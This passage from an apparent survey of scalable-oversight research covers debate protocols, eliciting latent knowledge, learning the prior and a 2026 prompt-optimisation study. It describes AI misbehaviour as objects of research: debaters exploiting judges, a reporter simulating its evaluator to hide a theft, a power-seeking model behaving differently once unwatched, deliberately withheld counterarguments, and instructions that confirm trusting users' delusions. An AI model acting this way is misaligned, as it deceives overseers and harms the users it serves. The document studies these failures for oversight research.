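The prover can gain only if it has more information than the estimator about a particular sub-claim. It also gets a reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's probability for the whole question. If the estimator rates the answer as almost certainly false, the prover rarely gets this reward.

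The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the argument needs every one. A dishonest estimator can give each a 90% chance and insist that exactly one is false, which would mean the conclusion has no chance of being true. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 10 percentage points on each sub-claim. If each sub-claim has ten parts, the error on each part can be as little as 1 percentage point.

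The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability $\rho$ if its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument with ten necessary steps has $\rho = 10$. Suppose instead the claim is that a majority of studies found a drug effective, and two-thirds of them did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

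To make up for the shrinking errors, the rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ in each round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument whose sub-claims it can answer gets an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. Against any prover, there is also an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power and limits the prover's average payoff to

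$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

Giving the estimator more computing power can make the error $\eta$ small. When $\eta$ is small enough, a prover that answers correctly 70% of the time can expect at most about 70% of the payoff that honesty guarantees. Training should then push the prover towards correct answers.

The first version of this proof had an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version of the paper uses the definition given here. There are still practical limits. The estimator's computing needs grow with the number of sub-claims, and ten at each step would multiply them by about a billion. Useful feedback takes roughly $\rho^d$ debates. At a depth of 5, that is 1,024 debates for a stability of 4 and 100,000 for a stability of 10. The proof also finds a good estimator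 through a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that such an estimator exists but not that ordinary training will find it.

If every available argument for a true answer is unstable, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe failure, because the judge does not accept anything false. But the expert on icebergs may still be unable to win. For mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, they suggest using proof-checking software and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

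### Mistakes that judges share

All these guarantees assume that the human verdict on the smallest claims is correct. If judges share a mistake, training teaches the debaters to exploit it. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggested the weaker assumption that judges are wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions and that nobody knows which. The debater arguing against a claim can then overrule the judge on that fraction of questions. In theory, the debater defending the claim wins only if its argument holds whichever questions the judge gets wrong, up to that fraction.

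It is hard to say what $\epsilon$ is a fraction of. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions. Skilled debaters might steer every debate to one of those 10,000 questions, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time. A developer could instead count mistakes among the questions that debaters raise, but these may be so strange that nobody knows how often people get them wrong.

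Wei Dai asked how anyone could set $\epsilon$ when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that for some questions, developers could compare ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that have more time. Otherwise, they might raise $\epsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* records that he was not very satisfied with this. The second method sets $\epsilon$ by what keeps the system useful, which may differ from how often judges are wrong. The value of $\epsilon$ acts as a prior about human error, and Armstrong's learner needed a similar prior for cases where careful feedback could not be trusted.

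The estimator needs a prior too. In the theory, every claim eventually breaks down into claims that a person can judge, but a forecast of sea levels in 2086 does not. One estimator might give a large rise a 30% chance and another 60%, each with matching probabilities for melting ice and warming water. Both would pass every consistency check. If they also agree on the claims that people can check today, such as what a tide gauge recorded last year, no payoff would favour either one. Bowkis and colleagues raise the related problem that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Ten forecasts built from the same data should count for much less than ten independent ones, but someone has to decide how much less.

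### From judged debates to unjudged questions

Training takes far more debates than people can judge, so *AI safety via debate* proposes using a model to judge most of them, similar to the reward model in RLHF. Developers can test this model by having people judge some of the same debates. But the debaters keep learning, and they benefit from finding arguments that the model and people judge differently, so a good result on earlier debates may not hold for later ones.

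In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model through debates on mathematics problems, with a weaker language model as the judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to win approval without being right. Accuracy levelled off below what models reach when trained on the true answers, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. They also warn that a weak judge may find it much harder to spot a bad argument about values than a bad step in a calculation.

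The results about P and PSPACE don't cover this step, because they describe which answers a judge could certify in a debate, not what a model learns from a limited number of debates. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing more capable AI systems should centre on learning. Carro and colleagues provide a little evidence from people. In a separate condition, participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as people who judged the claim they had read about, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

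Buhl and colleagues try to avoid relying on this kind of generalisation. They sketch the argument a developer would need to show that an AI research agent trained through debate is safe. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The developer would have to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means answering correctly nearly all the time, that the agent will stay this accurate during use, and that its remaining mistakes cannot together cause a disaster.

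To support the claim about continued use, they would keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions after deployment and regularly retrain it on the results, so new questions would become part of the training data. This works only if the agent cannot do serious harm before the next round of training, which is why the sketch keeps it isolated. It would not work for a single irreversible decision, such as approving the flood plan.

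Buhl and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their sketch and do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind yet. An agent might deliberately avoid trying out good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody can reliably rule this out. Trial debates in mathematics could measure how often judges are wrong, but the rate may differ in subjects without known answers.

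Debate, like amplification, has difficulty with knowledge that nobody can put into words. Barnes and Christiano concluded that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that a debate could verify, and became more interested in ways for people to trust what a model has learned from data.

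## Learning the prior: training on how a human would generalise

A neural network can learn things from data that nobody could establish in a debate, but people have to trust how it generalises. In 2020, Paul Christiano argued that this trust may be misplaced, because a network generalises according to its own inductive bias rather than a person's beliefs. Developers who train a network on questions people can check hope that it will answer every other question as truthfully as it can. It may instead learn to give whatever answer the overseer would accept, which may be simpler to learn.

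### A simple way to pass every check

In one of Christiano's examples, an AI model predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. People can check these predictions by waiting for Alice to speak. A good model probably also represents some of what Alice is thinking, because that helps it predict her words, but nobody can check a description of her thoughts.

Suppose developers also train the model to describe Alice's thoughts, and reward descriptions that are plausible and consistent. To answer honestly, the model needs an extra mechanism that turns its internal representation of Alice's mind into words. It can pass the checks without this mechanism by giving the answer it predicts its trainer would rate most highly. A model that predicts people well already has most of what it needs to do this.

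*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. A reporter, attached to the predictor, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label correctly.

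The result might be a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both get every training question right. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

It isn't obvious whether the human simulator or the direct translator is simpler. The human simulator has to include a model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. With a small predictor, the dictionary may well be shorter than the model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows as the predictor becomes larger and represents the world in less familiar ways, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If that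 model takes a million bits, a preference for simplicity favours the direct translator when the dictionary takes 200,000 bits, but the human simulator when it takes five million. The human simulator also needs fewer extra bits if the predictor already models people, because the reporter can reuse that model.

Many machine learning researchers are more hopeful. In his 2021 post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote that a large share of the optimists he had talked to expected that sufficiently capable models could learn to report their beliefs honestly. "Answer as well as you can" looks like a natural rule, and Christiano did not claim to have ruled out that models might learn it.

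Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that good feedback alone cannot guarantee that an AI system won't simulate its evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, any system that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances must simulate the evaluator. An evaluator who makes no mistakes in training, but would make some elsewhere, may still end up with a simulator if the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that do equally well in training. The proof shows that a simulator is possible in that case, but not that it is likely, and developers could avoid this by using a training method that favours suitable systems.

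Christiano also wanted a better prior because one that favours short programs can favour indirect ones. Imagine a programming language in which every character has to appear ten times in a row. A theory that takes 1,000 bits in an ordinary language takes 10,000 bits in this one. But a programmer could first write an interpreter for the ordinary language, which would take 2,000 bits instead of the usual 200, and then write the theory at its normal length. The total is only 3,000 bits, so the prior would give the indirect version much more weight.

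Christiano worried that neural networks might do something similar. Training could produce a process inside the network that has a better prior of its own and predicts well because doing so serves a goal nobody chose. That process might stop predicting well once nobody could check its predictions. If the system had a good prior from the start, a second one inside it would not improve its predictions.

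### Having people do the generalising

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes a way to use a human prior instead of the network's. Let $D$ be a set of past forecasting questions $x$ with known answers $y$, and let $D^*$ be a set of questions about the coming years. Developers would normally fit a network to $D$ and apply it to $D^*$. The network might then use whichever rule has the smallest weights or is easiest for the training procedure to find.

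If both sets were small, developers could hire someone to study $D$ and forecast every question in $D^*$, and they wouldn't need a network. If only $D^*$ were large, that person could forecast a random sample of it, and a network could learn from the sample to predict the forecasts they would make for the rest. Christiano's method is for cases where $D$ is also large, perhaps with billions of examples, too many for anyone to learn from by reading them.

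The method puts those lessons into a background text, $Z$. In the simplest version, this is a few pages of assumptions, forecasting methods and estimates that a person takes as given. People make two kinds of judgment about each candidate text. They judge $\text{Prior}(Z)$, which is how plausible the text is before anyone looks at $D$, and $P(y \mid x, Z)$, which is how likely answer $y$ to question $x$ would be if the text were true. The best text, $Z^*$, is the one that maximises

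$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z)$$

A person only has to consider one example from $D$ at a time. There are too many combinations of texts and examples for people to judge them all, so networks learn to predict both kinds of judgment. Beth Barnes worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI and called it imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) suggests asking people which of two texts is more plausible, since hardly anyone could give a numerical probability for a single text.

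Once the search has found $Z^*$, people use it to label a random sample of $D^*$. Developers train a final network on those labels and apply it to the rest of $D^*$.

The risky step is generalising from $D$ to $D^*$, because the future questions may differ in kind from the past ones. People take this step when they work out what $Z^*$ implies about a new question. The final network only has to generalise from a random sample of $D^*$ to the rest of $D^*$, which is ordinary IID generalisation. The networks used in the search must also be applied only to the kinds of case they were trained on, so as the search reaches new texts, developers have to collect human judgments about them and retrain the networks.

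On this approach, the correct judgment is the one a person would make after learning everything they could from $D$. This is a more limited ideal than 500 years of thought, because it adds experience of known cases but does not change how the person reasons.

### How the objective follows from Bayes' rule

The formula for $Z^*$ comes from treating each text as a hypothesis. Suppose that for someone who accepts a text, the answer to one question gives no extra information about the answer to another. The probability of all the answers in $D$ is then the product of their separate probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives

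$$P(Z \mid D) = \frac{\text{Prior}(Z) \prod_{(x,y) \in D} P(y \mid x, Z)}{P(D)}$$

$P(D)$ is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which text scores highest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and keeps the texts in the same order. $Z^*$ is therefore the text that a person would consider most probable after a perfect Bayesian update on all of $D$.

The most probable text can be a poor basis for a forecast. Suppose that after the update, one text has a 40% probability and implies that a sea wall will hold, while two others have 30% each and imply that it will fail. Someone who relies on the most probable text will expect the wall to hold, although the full posterior gives it a 60% chance of failing.

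Christiano said that $Z$ was meant to represent a full posterior. For example, a text about an epidemic might say that each infected person infects between 2 and 3 others on average, with every value in that range equally likely. The term $\log \text{Prior}(Z)$ then becomes a penalty for how far the text departs from the person's prior, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the prior spread the number evenly between 0 and 10, the penalty for narrowing it to between 2 and 3 is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The penalty for narrowing it to between 2.4 and 2.5 is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, so the more precise claim has to improve the fit to the data by at least another 2.3 to make up for the larger penalty.

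Barnes also said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the method was not intended to produce a single best guess. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) points out that Christiano also describes $Z^*$ as the set of assumptions that works best on past data, and that it is hard to see how the procedure as written could produce anything but a best guess. A text that described all three possibilities for the sea wall, with their probabilities, would avoid the problem if the search could find it.

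### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but can't identify the breeds, and they have no guidebook. $D$ contains photographs with the correct breed names, and all its huskies happen to be on snow. The photographs in $D^*$ are unlabelled, and some show huskies on grass.

Here, $Z$ is a set of instructions for identifying breeds. In one version, a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. In another, a photograph shows a husky if its bottom half has many white pixels. People who have never heard of huskies can still tell that the first is more sensible, because they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog rather than the ground beneath it.

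Suppose they give the wolf description a prior of $10^{-3}$ and the snow description a prior of $10^{-7}$. $D$ contains 500 photographs, and with either description people would give each correct label a probability of 0.95. Using natural logarithms, the two scores are

$$\text{wolf: } -6.91 + 500 \log 0.95 = -32.56, \qquad \text{snow: } -16.12 + 500 \log 0.95 = -41.77$$

The difference is 9.21, which corresponds to odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the wolf description. The whole difference comes from the prior, because both descriptions fit the photographs equally well.

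Now suppose that a neural network's inductive bias favours the snow rule by 20 to 1, because white pixels are easier to detect than the shape of a dog. Someone then adds a correctly labelled photograph of a husky on grass. The label has a probability of 0.95 under the wolf description and 0.05 under the snow description, so the odds shift by a factor of 19 towards the wolf description.

| Photographs in $D$ | Odds for wolf over snow, human prior | Odds for wolf over snow, network |
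|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 20 |
| 500 that fit both rules | 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 20 |
| One husky on grass added | 190,000 to 1 | 19 to 20 |
| Two huskies on grass added | 3.6 million to 1 | 18 to 1 |

The network needs two of these photographs before it favours the right rule, while the human prior favoured it from the start. For dogs, taking the two photographs would be easier than setting up a search for $Z$. The human prior is more useful where nobody can get the equivalent of a husky on grass, as with the sixty-year flood plan.

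Barnes admits the example is unrealistic in other ways. If $D$ is small and the breeds are easy to describe, the labellers could study the photographs and write their own guide. They would need the search only if the link between a dog's appearance and its breed were too complicated for them to work out from a few examples.

### Background texts too long to read

Christiano suggested that $Z$ might be as long as a whole library, because a few pages of background would not make someone forecast as well as a person who had practised on $D$ for years, let alone a network trained on all of it. People could consult $Z$ through amplification or debate, with AI assistants or debaters citing the relevant passages. To label a photograph of a husky, for example, someone might need only the entries on dogs that look like wolves.

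Such a text could also help with debates that depend on experience. In an example from Barnes, one debater says that considering energy is the best way to solve a physics problem, because it has worked on similar problems. The other says that considering forces has worked better. Without a background text, debaters would have to go back through the old problems every time they disagreed like this. If the system learns from those problems once and puts what it learned in the text, later debaters can quote it.

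To use a text of this size, amplification and debate must answer individual questions correctly and also estimate $\text{Prior}(Z)$, the plausibility of the whole text, which no experiment can check. Christiano thought this was only a slightly higher standard, since a system needs a sensible prior to answer hard questions anyway.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the difference may be larger. If a text makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is about 1 in 23,000. Real claims are not independent, so an accurate estimate depends on how they fit together, but a person can consider only a few at once. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show why checking small groups of claims may not be enough. Here are two sets of three claims about the number rolled.

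| Claims | Chance that each is true | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

A judge who checked every claim and every pair of claims would find no difference between the two sets, although the claims in the bottom row can't all be true. An honest debater could easily point this out when there are only three claims. In a library, the contradiction might involve hundreds of claims, and the honest debater might be no better at finding it than at finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

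Barnes identified another text that would be hard to beat, which tells people to copy the output of a large neural network trained on $D$. This text fits $D$ as well as the network does, but it leaves people relying on the network's inductive bias, which the method was supposed to avoid. So the human prior has to give it very little weight. If people gave it even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being good advice, it would start with about 23 times as much weight as the library of 1,000 independent claims. Whenever a text could explain the network's knowledge, Barnes wanted that text to win, but was unsure how to ensure this.

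### What a random sample can miss

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that even IID generalisation can allow catastrophic answers. Suppose developers train a model on $N$ answers and then use it for $10N$ more, and each answer has a 1 in $10N$ chance of being catastrophic. The model will probably get through training without giving a catastrophic answer, just as a rare shortcut can pass a random test in amplification. But there is about a 63% chance that it will give at least one during use.

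Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees only good average behaviour, and that developers would need something else, such as a version of adversarial training, to prevent rare failures. But he replied that without his method they could not begin to prevent them, because they would not know whether a particular answer was good or bad. With $Z^*$, people could at least recognise a bad answer once someone found it. He also accepted that an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool it.

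The guarantee weakens further if the world changes after people label their sample, because new questions will no longer come from the pool they sampled. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also repeats a warning from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that a system trained to generalise as people do may not do so. It might want power and give the answers people would give only because this helps it get power. It could then behave differently once it worked out that nobody would retrain it.

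### Circularity, cost and a mistaken human prior

One reader of Christiano's post asked whether the method just moves the problem to the network that predicts human judgments, since that network has a strange prior too. Christiano answered that a strange prior does little harm when training and test questions come from the same pool. Networks with different designs will still disagree on some questions, but a fresh random sample can show how often they do.

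The objection is harder to answer when people rely on AI assistants. Assistants that learned to help people with $D$ would have to generalise to help them with $D^*$. Christiano replied that developers should train separate assistants for $D^*$, or train the same ones on both sets. The reader then asked why developers shouldn't use amplification on $D^*$ alone and do without $Z$. Christiano answered that the result has to be as good as a network that has learned from $D$, so the people and their assistants also need what that network learned.

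Another reader doubted that developers could use a dangerous prior to find a safe one. If the network that searches for $Z$ contains a process with its own goals, that process could choose a text that looks harmless but later misleads people. People would have to notice this by reading the text, which is difficult if it is as long as a library of books.

The human prior may also be wrong, but people can still end up with a good text as long as $D$ contains the right evidence. In 1880, physicists might have given a text that included the aether 10,000 times as much weight as one that left it out. If $D$ contained four independent experiments whose results were each 19 times as likely without the aether, the odds would become about 13 to 1 in favour of the text that left it out.

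Mistakes in the labels can also overturn a correct prior. If the labels in $D$ come from overseers, four predictable errors of that strength would turn odds of 10,000 to 1 for "this is the correct answer" into odds of 13 to 1 for "this is the answer people approve". The method is safest when $D$ records what happened, as it does for old forecasts. $D$ may contain no relevant evidence on how many people should exist, in which case two people who started with different views would end up with different texts.

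Another objection, which also applies to amplification, is that the method may take more resources than training a network directly on $D$, so developers may prefer direct training. Searching through texts may be much harder than adjusting a network's weights, and it also requires human judgments. Christiano was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve such problems, and suggested having a model imitate how people come up with and revise candidate texts. He later said that $Z$ would probably have to be about as large as the network and look quite like its weights, and wondered whether the method partly restated the original problem. By 2021 he also thought that people would sometimes need another neural network to translate between a model's concepts and human language. That network would have to learn from labelled cases, so it could become a human simulator.

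Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a failure that could occur even if the search were feasible. The text that best predicts what the vault's camera will show might not use the concepts of a diamond or a thief. People who adopted it could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was safe. Similarly, a text that predicts the reading of every tide gauge might contain nothing people would recognise as a flooded home.

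In the AXRP interview, Barnes said that nobody yet had a version of the method that seemed likely to work. The main difficulty was finding a form for $Z$ that people could understand and that was about as easy to optimise as a neural network.

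## Writing learned assumptions in readable form: proposals and a 2026 experiment

A neural network stores what it learns as millions or billions of numbers called weights. Learning the prior requires the same knowledge in a form that people can use to predict labels and can judge for plausibility. The forms that are easiest to read tend to hold much less knowledge than the weights.

### Three forms for the background text

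The simplest form is a few pages of plain text, which people could read in full and argue about line by line. But a network trained directly on ten million tide readings might pick up thousands of small regularities that a few pages would leave out, such as how an east wind changes the tide in one harbour.

A longer text would help. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives the example of someone who can spend a few hours with Wikipedia before answering each question. This person could draw on far more than anyone can remember, but would still reason as people do. However, people wrote Wikipedia, and learning the prior has to produce its text by searching for the one that best explains the data.

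Christiano originally thought that nobody would have to write the library out. A second model, $M_Z$, would produce whichever passage a person needed. It would relate the whole text to slightly simpler ones, then those to still simpler ones, until it reached passages a person could read directly. If each passage led to ten simpler ones, there would be 100 million passages after eight steps, but a person following up one question would read only nine. In Geoffrey Irving's version, the model makes statements about the task, perhaps with probabilities, and people can ask it to explain any term they don't understand.

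Another option is to keep the network and add notes on what its parts do. In a network that identifies dogs, the notes might label one group of neurons "pointed ears" and another "white pixels at the bottom of the photograph". Someone who read the second label would know to give the network a low prior. The network keeps all its knowledge, and developers can train it in the usual way. But people would be judging the notes rather than the weights, so they would trust the network too much if the notes left out the white pixels.

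### Why the text may end up resembling the weights

About a year after proposing the method, Christiano came to expect that $Z$ would look much like a network's weights, and so he moved away from the idea of a huge text accessed through a second model. Irving took a similar view in *Learning the smooth prior*, an April 2022 post that includes a discussion with the researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. He thought $Z$ would probably be weights or contain a "homomorphic image" of them, which roughly means a simplified copy that preserves how the parts relate.

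Size is one reason to expect this. Developers want forecasts as good as the network's, so the text has to contain whatever information in the network improves its forecasts. A network with 30 billion two-byte weights takes up 60 gigabytes. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes, so a text as large as the network would fill 100,000 books. Much of what the weights store may be redundant, but language is an inefficient way to record that a slightly darker patch in one corner of an image makes "husky" 0.3% more likely.

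The second model, $M_Z$, also brings back an earlier problem, because it is a neural network and people see only the passages it produces. Like the reporter that simulates a human, it could learn to write passages that people find convincing while its predictions depend on something else. If $Z$ had the same structure as the network, there would be less opportunity for this, because people would be reading what makes the predictions.

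### Reading what a network has learned

People would need a lot of help to understand $Z$ if it were made of weights. Interpretability researchers try to provide that help by working out what the parts of a trained network do. Beth Barnes compared learning the prior to "microscope AI", Chris Olah's idea that people could train a network and then study it to find out what it knows. Both ideas need an understandable representation of everything a network knows. Microscope AI would extract this representation from a trained network, while learning the prior would search through possible representations directly. This difference may disappear if $Z$ turns out to be weights.

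Researchers have found it hard to produce such accounts. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 overview, they first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept and did not find them. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, including one that seemed to represent God in a network of 512 neurons. On closer study, such a combination might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no clear connection to religion. Different teams produced different maps of the same model.

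In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles", roughly the positive and negative sides of each neuron, have one main job. *I Can See Everything*, an essay about the result, calls it an important advance that some people overstated. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so the remaining 10% would still be 200,000, and a label for each neuron doesn't explain how the neurons work together. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes an earlier warning from Olah that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

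A partial account of a network may help people find some of its problems, but it is a poor basis for estimating $\text{Prior}(Z)$ because the snow rule may be in the unexplained part.

### Judging a whole text from a few sentences at a time

Even if researchers could turn all of a network's knowledge into sentences, $S_1$ to $S_N$, someone would have to judge them together. The prior probability of the text is the probability that every sentence is true:

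$$\text{Prior}(Z) = P(S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_N)$$

The probability that every sentence is true is zero if any one of them is certainly false. Otherwise, it depends on how the sentences are related, as in these three texts of 1,000 sentences, where each sentence is 99% likely to be true.

| How the sentences are related | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| They are all equivalent | 99% |
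| Each depends only on the one before it | 90% |
| They are all independent | 0.004% |

In the middle row, whenever one sentence is true, the next is true with probability 0.9999, so the result is $0.99 \times 0.9999^{999}$, or about 0.90. The first and last sentences are still almost independent. Someone who compared a few randomly chosen sentences from this text could easily conclude that all its sentences were independent, and would then underestimate the prior by a factor of about 20,000.

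Irving argued that text produced by a neural network may well change gradually. Many such models turn points in an internal "latent space" into sentences, and nearby points give similar sentences. His example starts with "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and moves in small steps to "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". At first only a word or two changes, such as "large" to "big". Neighbouring sentences are strongly correlated, but the first and last are unrelated. Bowman and colleagues had already built a language model that produced such sequences, though they were messier.

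Irving had hoped that each sentence would be independent of all the others once a person knew a small number, $n$, of its neighbours. He concluded that the latent space rules this out, because smaller steps always produce more sentences correlated with the first. Correlation alone doesn't quite show this, because in the middle row of the table a sentence's two neighbours carry all the relevant information, however many sentences there are. But a hundred sentences about huskies may be more like a hundred imperfect reports of the same facts, each of which can add a little to the others. There is also no natural place to divide Irving's sequence into a text about dogs and a text about tomatoes.

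Bowman's model also sometimes produced a sentence next to its opposite, such as "i can't do it" followed by "i can do it". A background text that asserted both would have a prior of zero. The model could instead assign them probabilities of 80% and 20%, but people would then have to judge whether a vast collection of probabilities was plausible.

Irving next considered whether people could calculate the prior of the whole text from the probabilities of all its groups of up to $n$ sentences. The four-sided die example showed that pairs are not always enough, and larger groups can fail too. Suppose someone tosses 20 coins and makes 21 claims: that each coin landed heads, and that the total number of heads is odd. Any 20 of these claims can be true together, but all 21 cannot, because 20 is even. If the last claim were instead that the number of heads is even, all 21 could be true, yet every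 group of 20 or fewer claims would have the same probability as before. A judge who looked only at those probabilities could not tell the contradictory text from the consistent one.

This contradiction is easy to explain, so an honest debater could expose it. Shah thought developers would need a way to stop debaters from using Irving's assumption where it fails. Developers could also try to show that a fairly simple counterargument always exists. Irving wanted to understand the failures well enough to know how large a safety margin to leave.

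In a later comment, Irving wrote that he did not see how a model could communicate statistical knowledge to people without some simplifying assumption. Developers would then have to either show that the simplified probabilities are close enough to the model's own for the available safety margins, or restrict the AI system to acting only on knowledge that people can interpret. The second option would require something like a solution to the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator.

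### Instructions short enough to read

These difficulties are much smaller when the text is short enough for one person to read in full. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested whether such a text could reveal reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flawed reward. Reinforcement learning stores the exploit in the model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll instead kept the weights fixed and optimized the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before it starts a task.

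They used a method called GEPA. One language model, the executor, does many training tasks with the current instructions, and a reward function scores its answers. Another model, the optimiser, reads the tasks, answers and scores, and writes new instructions. GEPA keeps the best versions and repeats the process. The executor's weights never change, so anything learned has to be in the instructions.

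Biddulph and Carroll deliberately put a flaw in the reward in each of three settings:

| Setting | What the flawed reward favours |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half with a hint at a wrong answer | Following the hint |
| Simulated users with false or speculative beliefs | Agreeing with users who have trusted AI advice uncritically, but not with sceptical ones |
| Chains of words linked by phrases, such as "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", which the model then criticises | Hiding weak links from the AI grader that reads the criticism |

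They then checked whether the instructions described the exploit, and whether the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it in their written reasoning. In all three settings, a significant majority of the instructions that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit, while the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently, even when they exploited the reward about as often.

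The setting with simulated users shows the difference most clearly. One set of optimised instructions told the executor to use records of past conversations to classify each user as a "skeptic" or a "believer", then debunk the skeptic's suspicions and confirm the believer's. Models trained by reinforcement learning only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they did not share a user's delusion, and very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

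The comparison somewhat favours the instructions, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. Exploits in programming tasks, for example, usually take planning, which is easier to notice in the reasoning.

They also had a language model delete the passages that described the exploit. The flawed reward generally fell, the rate of exploitation fell, and performance on the intended task rose. The instructions therefore contained useful advice as well as exploits, and at least some of that advice remained after the deletion.

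The deletion sometimes left harmful lines in place. One described the executor as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". When a question came with a fake grading script, this line made the executor more likely to copy the wrong answer from it. Another line recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which tended to make the executor confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could catch such lines by reading the instructions carefully, since each run produces only one set.

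An exploit can also be missing from the instructions because the executor already uses it without being told to. In an early version of the word-chain task, the executor often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation. The researchers had to ask for criticism more firmly before they could test whether the reward led the model to hide weak links.

In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA may be a weaker way to search, since it makes a few large changes where reinforcement learning makes many small ones. The researchers partly closed the gap by giving the optimiser examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning, even when the examples left out that model's reasoning. This suggests that some of the missing strategies can be written down once the optimiser has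 examples of them.

### How close this comes to learning the prior

One reader said the method strongly resembles imitative generalisation, Barnes's name for learning the prior, and knew of no earlier experiments on that idea. Both methods search for a readable text that leads to good results on the training data. The lower reward in two settings also fits Christiano's expectation that requiring readable text would reduce performance.

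But GEPA kept whichever versions of the instructions earned the most reward, without scoring them against a human prior, so it kept the advice to encourage delusions. People, or a model acting for them, rejected that advice only after the search ended.

A human prior might not have excluded the advice. Suppose people considered it a million times less plausible than honest instructions, which is a penalty of $\log 10^6$, or about 13.8. If the exploit improved the fit to the rewards by 0.02 per example, it would overcome the penalty after about 690 examples. More data would increase its advantage, because the reward is wrong in the same way each time. Deleting the passage is like giving it a prior of zero, which no amount of reward can overcome, but someone first has to recognise that the passage is harmful.

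The experiment also had a language model follow the instructions directly, instead of having people use them to label new cases. The leftover lines show that the model may not read the instructions as a person would. Hardly anyone would take a list of technical words as a reason to confirm a stranger's delusion. The model also brings its own knowledge and inductive bias to every case, which the instructions might not mention.

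An experiment closer to Christiano's proposal would have people rate the plausibility of candidate instructions during the search and then apply the winning version to cases of a different kind. Readers of the 2026 work suggested smaller steps, such as repeating the search from different random starting points to see whether it produced similar instructions. They also suggested comparing the internal activity of a model trained by reinforcement learning with that of a model following the instructions, which might reveal what the text had left out.

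### Priors that favour natural text

Researchers have already used priors to search for prompts, though the priors came from language models. A search for only the prompt most likely to produce a given answer tends to find unintelligible strings. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the problem having too many solutions. It treats prompts as hypotheses and samples from a Bayesian posterior, which gives effective, readable prompts.

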